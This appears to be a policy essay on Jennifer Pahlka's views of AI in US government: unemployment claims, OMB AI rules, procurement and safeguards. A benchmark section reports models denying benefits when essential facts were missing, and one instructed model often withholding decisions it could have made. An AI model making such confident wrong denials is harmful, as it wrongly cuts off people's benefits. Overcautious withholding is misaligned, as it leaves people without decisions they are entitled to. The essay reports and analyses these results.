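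Nevada reports much larger gains. Its chief information officer, Timothy Galluzi, told StateScoop in an interview that using AI to prescreen claims had made approvals 30 times faster, with 99.99% accuracy. Those figures are his own. Colorado's experience shows why a controlled trial matters. All eight adjudicators called the tool useful, and comparing it only with the old questionnaires would have made it look like a success. The Center for Civic Futures, a nonprofit, gave the project an award, and Stanford Law School's *Stanford RegLab and Colorado Labor Department Receive Award for AI Adjudication Tool* says the project's commitment to evaluation set it apart.

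Pahlka and Allen agreed that using more AI is the wrong goal for an agency, since a spreadsheet is sometimes enough and some tasks aren't worth doing at all. Pahlka would rather find out whether a distinction between two kinds of resignation matters than help an adjudicator make it faster.

She raises the same doubt about unemployment insurance as a whole. She told Allen that it was a reasonable way to help people through the pandemic because the disruption was temporary, but someone who loses a job to AI is much less likely to get it back. The programme might still work if governments became very good at retraining people, but she wants them to ask whether it is the right programme to deliver. She didn't propose a replacement. Without one, a state that simplifies its rules could end up with a much better system for temporary unemployment, which is becoming less common.

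### Cowen's fairer judge

In March 2025, Tyler Cowen asked Pahlka on Conversations with Tyler how government should prepare for AGI, and whether that just meant firing a lot of people. Pahlka replied that the social safety net consists largely of paperwork, and that many of the people doing it had really wanted to help others. She thought AI would probably displace some of them, but she hoped to move people to higher-value work. For example, a food stamp caseworker might get to talk and listen to clients.

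Cowen said AGI could do that too, on a large scale and with better judgement. When Pahlka said people want to know they are dealing with a human, he answered that he would like a personal chauffeur. He said that if AGI was fairer, people should just have to accept it. She then suggested that a caseworker could show empathy and refer people to other services, but he said chatbots were already great at empathy. Pahlka conceded that AGI might be able to do these things, and said its nearness was "disrupting my thinking on this". She still thought people would have valuable work to do, because government leaves many needs unmet. She also thought it would take a long time to learn which of those needs AGI could address.

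Cowen's argument depends on AGI being fairer, but tests of earlier models show one way they were not. For *Learning When Not to Decide* (2026), Afane, Ouyang and colleagues wrote 250 questions about Colorado unemployment law. They left essential facts out of 56% of them, so the right answer to those was that nobody could decide yet. All the systems had the same legal materials.

| System | Correct when the facts were complete | Correct when facts were missing |
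|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 8% |
| Gemini 3 | 90% | 15% |
| GPT 5.2 | 85% | 30% |
| NotebookLM | 90% | 8% |
| GPT 5.2 with detailed instructions | 68% | 90% |
| Sonnet 4.5 with RegLab's checklist method | 89% | 89% |

With an ordinary prompt, the models usually made a decision even when information was missing. Sonnet 4.5 wrongly denied benefits in 68% of the incomplete cases. Detailed instructions often led GPT 5.2 to withhold a decision even when it had all the information it needed. RegLab's method used one stage to list the facts that the law required, another to check each against the case, and a third to review the result. The system gave a decision only if nothing essential was missing. Much of the failure therefore came from how people had set the models up. However, facts in real cases can be ambiguous or disputed as well as missing.

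This test also lacks a human score, which a fair comparison needs. Caseworkers may not be very accurate. Magesh and colleagues cite an estimate that 44% of food stamp denials are incorrect, and say that outcomes can depend more on the adjudicator than on the facts. Cowen could be right that a machine would do better, but software can also repeat one mistake across a whole state. An automated system in Michigan falsely accused more than 20,000 people of unemployment fraud in the 2010s, and some had their wages garnished before the errors came to light.

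### Politics and incentives

In September 2024 Pahlka appeared on a panel with Sam Hammond, an economist who works on AI policy at the Foundation for American Innovation. Statecraft's *How to Build State Capacity* (2024) includes a question about whether AI would make the state capacity debate obsolete. Her 2026 interviews suggest it won't. If AI makes it easy to find and rewrite bad rules, progress will depend even more on whether anyone is willing to repeal them.

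Jordan Schneider was more hopeful. He supposed that 6,000 of New Jersey's pages were requirements everyone would agree to drop, such as those for faxes and ink signatures. He thought AI could remove those and then present legislators with perhaps ten real choices, such as whether single mothers should get more than two-parent households. He asked Pahlka twice how far reform could go before it reached that kind of conflict. She said she didn't know and wouldn't give a percentage, so he guessed 80%.

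San Francisco's experience suggests that getting that far may be hard, even in what should have been an easier case. Departments there wanted to change only 36% of the reports they could, and the board still split over that list. Reports are not benefit rules, so this doesn't refute him. But his plan depends on easily separating uncontroversial rules from disputed ones, and the supervisors couldn't agree on which reports were which.

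The economist James Broughel (2026), in *A Busier Government, Not a Better One*, doubts that more capable agencies will govern better. He was answering an essay by the legal scholar Nick Caputo, not Pahlka. His main example is the public comments that federal agencies must invite on proposed regulations. A detailed comment used to take a lot of work to write, which suggested that its sender had a stake in the matter and knew something about it. AI lets anyone produce one with little effort. If agencies respond by discounting all detailed comments, knowledgeable people will stop writing them. Fake comments were a problem before generative AI. New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on the 2017 repeal of net neutrality were fabricated.

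Officials' incentives would stay the same. Broughel expects them to use AI to write better-looking justifications while the real reasons for their decisions remain hidden. Caputo replied that Congress, the courts and the public could use AGI to check agencies' reasoning, which might change those incentives, though he accepted that legal reforms would probably be necessary too.

Broughel's objection applies to part of Pahlka's case. A search tool helps an official who wants to know whether the fax rule is real, but an agency that wants to keep its faxes could use the same tool to search thousands of pages for anything that seems to support them. Pahlka's programme partly accounts for this, since it would change hiring, procedure and oversight as well as technology. But those reforms need legislation and years of work, and an agency can start using a language model much sooner. If agencies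 get the tools before the reforms, officials will use them under the incentives they have now.

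## Rules for government's own use of AI

Pahlka accepts that agencies need rules for using AI, but she expects those rules to stop useful projects more often than reckless ones. An agency that is short of skilled staff and afraid of blame will apply any rule as strictly as it can, so safeguards that look reasonable end up blocking useful work. She thinks an agency's skills will matter more than how strict the limits on its AI are.

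In *Testimony* (2024), her written statement to the Senate's homeland security committee for 10 January 2024, Pahlka said that Congress could constrain agencies heavily and still get the harms it feared, or order them to rush into AI and still see no benefit. She said the result would depend on whether agencies had people who understood their systems, the policy goals and the technology. She called President Biden's executive order on AI a reasonable balance, and said AI safety experts were better placed to discuss constraints.

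In September 2024, she developed the argument in an essay, *AI meets the cascade of rigidity*. To show that capacity matters, she compared two recent services, neither of which used AI as far as she knew. The IRS built its tax tool, Direct File, with an internal team that tested and revised it, and 90% of surveyed users rated it excellent or above average. The Department of Education relied on rigid contracts for its new student aid form, though it had other options. It lost track of 70,000 emails containing proof of income and found them too late for some colleges to make aid offers in time. Direct File had the easier job because it was only a pilot, but Pahlka also recommends starting small.

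### The letter to the White House budget office

On ChinaTalk, Pahlka said that she and Dan Ho had sent OMB a letter that "restated" this essay, but the letter predates the essay by ten months, and the essay cites it. The letter went out on the letterhead of Stanford RegLab (2023) on 30 November 2023, after OMB published its draft guidance on 1 November.

Six people signed the letter, including a former justice of California's Supreme Court and a man who had spent three decades at the Social Security Administration. They praised much of the draft, especially its requirement to test AI in real conditions, but objected mainly to its breadth. OMB attached a long list of duties to "rights-impacting" AI and presumed that this included any AI with a meaningful influence on access to government benefits or services, which it didn't define. They argued that the phrase could cover campsite permits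 and the price of posting a parcel. The Postal Service has used machines to read addresses since 1965, and an official who read the rule literally might conclude that people had to be allowed to opt out of this.

The draft let an agency's chief AI officer waive requirements, but the signatories doubted that many would, since an official who waives a safeguard takes the blame if something goes wrong.

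### How a consultation rule could harden

One requirement in OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) was that agencies consult affected groups about rights-impacting AI, as far as practicable. If the feedback was negative, they "must consider not deploying the AI" or must consider withdrawing it. The letter and the essay together suggest how this would turn into a ban:

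1. Each department, agency and bureau writes its own memo on the requirement, a little more specific and prescriptive than the one above it.
2. Officials look for an established way to consult and choose formal rulemaking, in which an agency publishes a proposal and considers public comments. Because AI is new, internal reviewers are extra careful.
3. The process takes years. Pahlka gives an average of four, by which time the technology is long out of date.
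4. Some of the comments are hostile, as they would be for almost any use of AI in government.
5. Several layers of managers must approve the launch. Any one of them can stop it, and none wants to be the person who ignored a warning.

The choice of rulemaking is the weakest step in the essay's argument. OMB's draft let agencies consult by watching people use the system, handing out a feedback form or holding a meeting, and it didn't require a format that needed clearance under the Paperwork Reduction Act. The four-year average comes from a study of 16 major rules by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency. A footnote in the letter cites other researchers' estimate that most rules take one to two years, but the essay omits this.

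OMB also changed the line about negative feedback to say, as Pahlka acknowledges in the essay, that such feedback did not automatically require an agency to stop using the AI. She still thought one nervous official could block a project. She cites the GPS software as a precedent, because officials had already turned a suggestion into a requirement there. In her one example of AI guidance going wrong, a policymaker responsible for a health data programme told researchers that some of the programmes submitting data could not use "algorithms", which would have ruled out basic mathematical analysis. The mistake was eventually corrected, so the example shows officials overreacting but not doing lasting damage.

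### What the rules require now

The Trump administration replaced the Biden rules in April 2025 with OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). It tells agencies to remove needless bureaucracy but keeps minimum practices for what it calls high-impact AI. Agencies must test such a system before deploying it, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators, provide human oversight, offer appeals and take feedback. They had until April 2026 to document these practices, and must stop using any system that doesn't comply.

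Small, temporary pilots are exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them. That officer can also waive a requirement that would increase overall risk or seriously impede critical operations. The officer must renew the waiver every year, and the agency must publish a summary of the reasons. The rules don't cover AI in national security systems.

On several points, the rules are now close to what the letter requested:

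| Subject | Draft, November 2023 | The letter's request | Rules since April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI covered | Its output is "a basis" for a decision affecting rights | "The principal basis" | "A principal basis" |
| Negative feedback | Consider not using the AI | Consider what the feedback implies for the design and use of the AI | Let people give feedback, where appropriate, and use it in decisions |
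| Appeals | A way to contest the AI's effects, and a human alternative | Use existing appeals | Human review and appeal, when appropriate; existing processes can serve |
| Unequal results between groups | Don't use the AI if the agency can't adequately reduce them | Allow AI that is less unequal than the current process | No equivalent ban; agencies assess and monitor for unlawful discrimination |

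This doesn't show that the letter caused the changes. Friedler and Selbst (2026), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, trace both administrations' rules to a decade of advocacy by civil society, industry and academics. The ACLU (2025), a civil liberties organisation, led a coalition that urged the new administration to keep the Biden safeguards, pointing out that federal law required some of them.

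Since then, some agencies have moved in the opposite direction from what Pahlka predicted. In August 2026 the federal personnel office advised that AI used to help evaluate job applicants probably falls outside the stricter category (Alder, 2026, *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use*). In October *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026) reported that the department's chief AI officer could now waive any requirement in its AI directive, even for prohibited uses. Perhaps officials read rules strictly when they expect blame for taking risks, and loosely when their leaders are pressing them to adopt AI. But both examples come from near the top of the hierarchy, and staff further down may still be as cautious as Pahlka says.

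### New York's law on public employees

Pahlka's other example of a rule that goes too far comes from New York. She told Jordan Schneider that the state had passed a law "saying you cannot change a public servant's job because of AI". She understood the logic but called the law a terrible mistake. She fears that after people get over their distrust of AI, older laws will still prevent government from using it. Schneider thought New York would drop the law once neighbouring states became ten times more effective, and Pahlka hoped he was right.

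She didn't name the law, but it is probably the LOADinG Act of 2024 (the Legislative Oversight of Automated Decision-making in Government Act). How strong her criticism is depends on what the law forbids. If it only stops agencies from dismissing people because of AI, a caseworker could still move from paperwork to talking with clients, the change she had described to Tyler Cowen. A ban on changing anyone's duties would prevent that.

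Cowen expected public-sector unions to fight AGI because they exist partly to protect jobs, and he asked Pahlka whether to get rid of the unions. She said she didn't know whether the country should or could. She criticised unions for shielding the few poor performers, but valued any protection they gave to civil servants' independence.

Job protection can also serve the public, because human oversight needs people to do it. In *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*, Will (2026) reports that an IT official at the Department of Agriculture called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts. This supports Pahlka's view that a safeguard is only as good as the agency's ability to carry it out. It is also a reason to be careful about letting agencies replace the staff who would do the checking.

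### The case for safeguards first

Supporters of strong safeguards focus on the harm an agency's use of AI could do to individuals. Sill (2026), in *Government agencies must be held responsible for negative outcomes*, written for the libertarian Reason Foundation, gives the example of a system that wrongly flags a benefits application as suspicious, which delays help. In another example, police software links the wrong person or car to an investigation, and officers question someone uninvolved. Sill agrees that AI can speed up routine work, but he wants clear rules, human oversight and enforceable accountability for both agencies' own systems and their vendors'.

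The Revolving Door Project, a progressive watchdog group, objects to who is in charge. In *The Live, Dangerous, Lopsided Experiment of AI in Government*, Brown (2026) argues that AI is worsening problems of transparency and accountability under leaders who oppose democracy. If so, giving officials more discretion, as Pahlka wants, is risky even if they are competent, because a skilled agency can use AI effectively for a bad purpose.

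Data & Society, a research institute, defended the 2023 draft that Pahlka wanted to narrow. In *Response to OMB's Artificial Intelligence Draft Memorandum*, Friedler and Chen (2023) supported presuming that certain uses of AI affect people's rights and requiring agencies to meet a minimum standard before using AI in those ways. This puts the burden on the agency, whereas in the Michigan unemployment fraud cases it fell on the people the software had falsely accused.

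The IRS used models to help choose whom to audit, and researchers found pronounced racial disparities in the results. Upturn (2023), a nonprofit that works on technology and justice, noted that testing had also found ways to reduce the disparities. It wanted OMB to require testing and mitigation, and warned that the draft made waivers too easy. The letter's signatories, one of whom had worked on the audit research, also wanted testing. But they objected to banning a tool whenever an agency couldn't remove its disparities, because the existing process might be worse.

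Pahlka made a similar comparison for food stamps. She told the Senate that one in six eligibility decisions was substantively wrong, or 44% if procedural errors are included. The letter had given only the 44% figure, which makes caseworkers look worse than they are at deciding who qualifies. Even one in six is a poor record, and a rule that rejected a more accurate tool for being imperfect would leave applicants worse off.

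That argument only works if an agency knows how fair its current process is, and few do. According to the letter itself, 21 of 25 agencies reported serious problems with the data they needed to assess equity. Until they have that data, nobody can check a claim that AI is fairer than the process it replaces.

### Telling good barriers from bad ones

Neither side has counted what the rules stop. Pahlka offers examples and a plausible mechanism, but no list of AI projects that the federal rules stopped. Supporters of safeguards can point to real harms, but those harms may have occurred because an agency ignored the rules or because the rules were too weak.

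A useful record would show, for each project an agency delayed or dropped, which requirement held it up, for how long, and what testing had found. If the same tool later worked well elsewhere, the requirement probably blocked something useful, but if it failed, the delay was justified. Researchers could also compare appeals and complaints about systems with and without waivers, but agencies choose which systems get waivers, so any difference might reflect that choice. A fairer test would be to randomly assign similar low-risk projects to a lighter or fuller review, then compare delays, errors and costs. Even that would miss projects that staff never proposed because they expected too much paperwork.

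### Buying AI like pencils

Cowen thought the rise of AI might privatise much of government through procurement, since the United States government doesn't generally have AI of its own. Pahlka answered that the government could learn to buy and manage AI well, but that it now buys software "the way we buy pencils and cars".

In her Senate testimony, she illustrated this with the experience of Jez Humble, who tried to buy cloud computing while working at 18F, a federal digital services team. Cloud customers benefit from paying for whatever capacity they turn out to need, but the contracting officer insisted on a fixed amount. After two hours, the officer explained that when the government orders 100 sandbags, it gets 100 sandbags. Humble eventually bought the service, on worse terms than a company would get.

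This kind of purchase suits AI even less. Pahlka pointed out that a system developed on one hospital's patients can perform very differently at another hospital, so an agency has to keep testing after it buys. She also told senators that AI systems are learning all the time. Most models don't keep learning once in use, but vendors replace them often, which causes much the same problem for a buyer.

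Pahlka wants agencies to have enough technical staff to choose AI, run it and own the resulting service. Otherwise, she told Cowen, government may end up privatising its operations along with its software. California's unemployment agency was far from having that capacity when she arrived in 2020. It had been working on buying a new system for 11 years, yet nobody there understood how the existing systems worked together. On ChinaTalk, she said that AI has made software cheaper to write but government contracts don't reflect this, and she predicted that government wouldn't pay less for decades.

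Better contracts can solve part of this. Pahlka told senators that vendors sometimes charge agencies extra for their own data, even when the agencies have a legal right to it. OMB's current rules advise agencies to secure those rights and avoid dependence on one supplier. The General Services Administration, which handles much federal purchasing, issued a new contract clause for AI in autumn 2026. Will (2026) reports in *‘Hallelujah’* that some people who had commented on it were relieved but still worried about how it would work in practice. Agencies will still need people who can tell whether vendors are keeping to the terms.

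### Sovereignty and the AI companies

Cowen also asked whether Peru would still be a sovereign nation after 15 years if it ran its schools, social services and much of its military on American AI. Pahlka said she couldn't answer, but expected some countries to take drastic steps to stay independent. She wondered whether companies might tailor AI to a country's needs. Cowen replied that France might hire Anthropic, which would then "in a sense" run the French government. Pahlka agreed that this would be a very different world.

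She thought the United States had a more immediate problem. Earlier transformational technologies had grown out of government funding, often from the Pentagon, but AI had not, so officials didn't really understand it. The government still had to work out its relationship with the AI companies. Seventeen months later, Tucker (2026) reported in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* that many details of a new process for advanced AI were still confidential.

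That is about as close as the interviews come to discussing the regulation of frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced models. They also hardly touch on catastrophic risk. Pahlka's hosts mostly asked about public agencies, and she limited the 2024 essay to AI inside government, so these omissions are weak evidence of her overall views.

Two of her written statements are slightly more relevant to rules for government's own use of AI. In her testimony, she warned against using AI to cope with rules too complex for people to follow, and said she didn't want to live in a world where only AI could tell soldiers when they may shoot. In November 2023, she also signed a second letter to OMB, with Ho, Todd Park and others. According to Stanford HAI's *Responses to OMB's Request for Comment on Draft Policy Guidance* (2023), the letter argued that the risks of a limited set of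 generative models shouldn't weaken the government's general commitment to open AI development.
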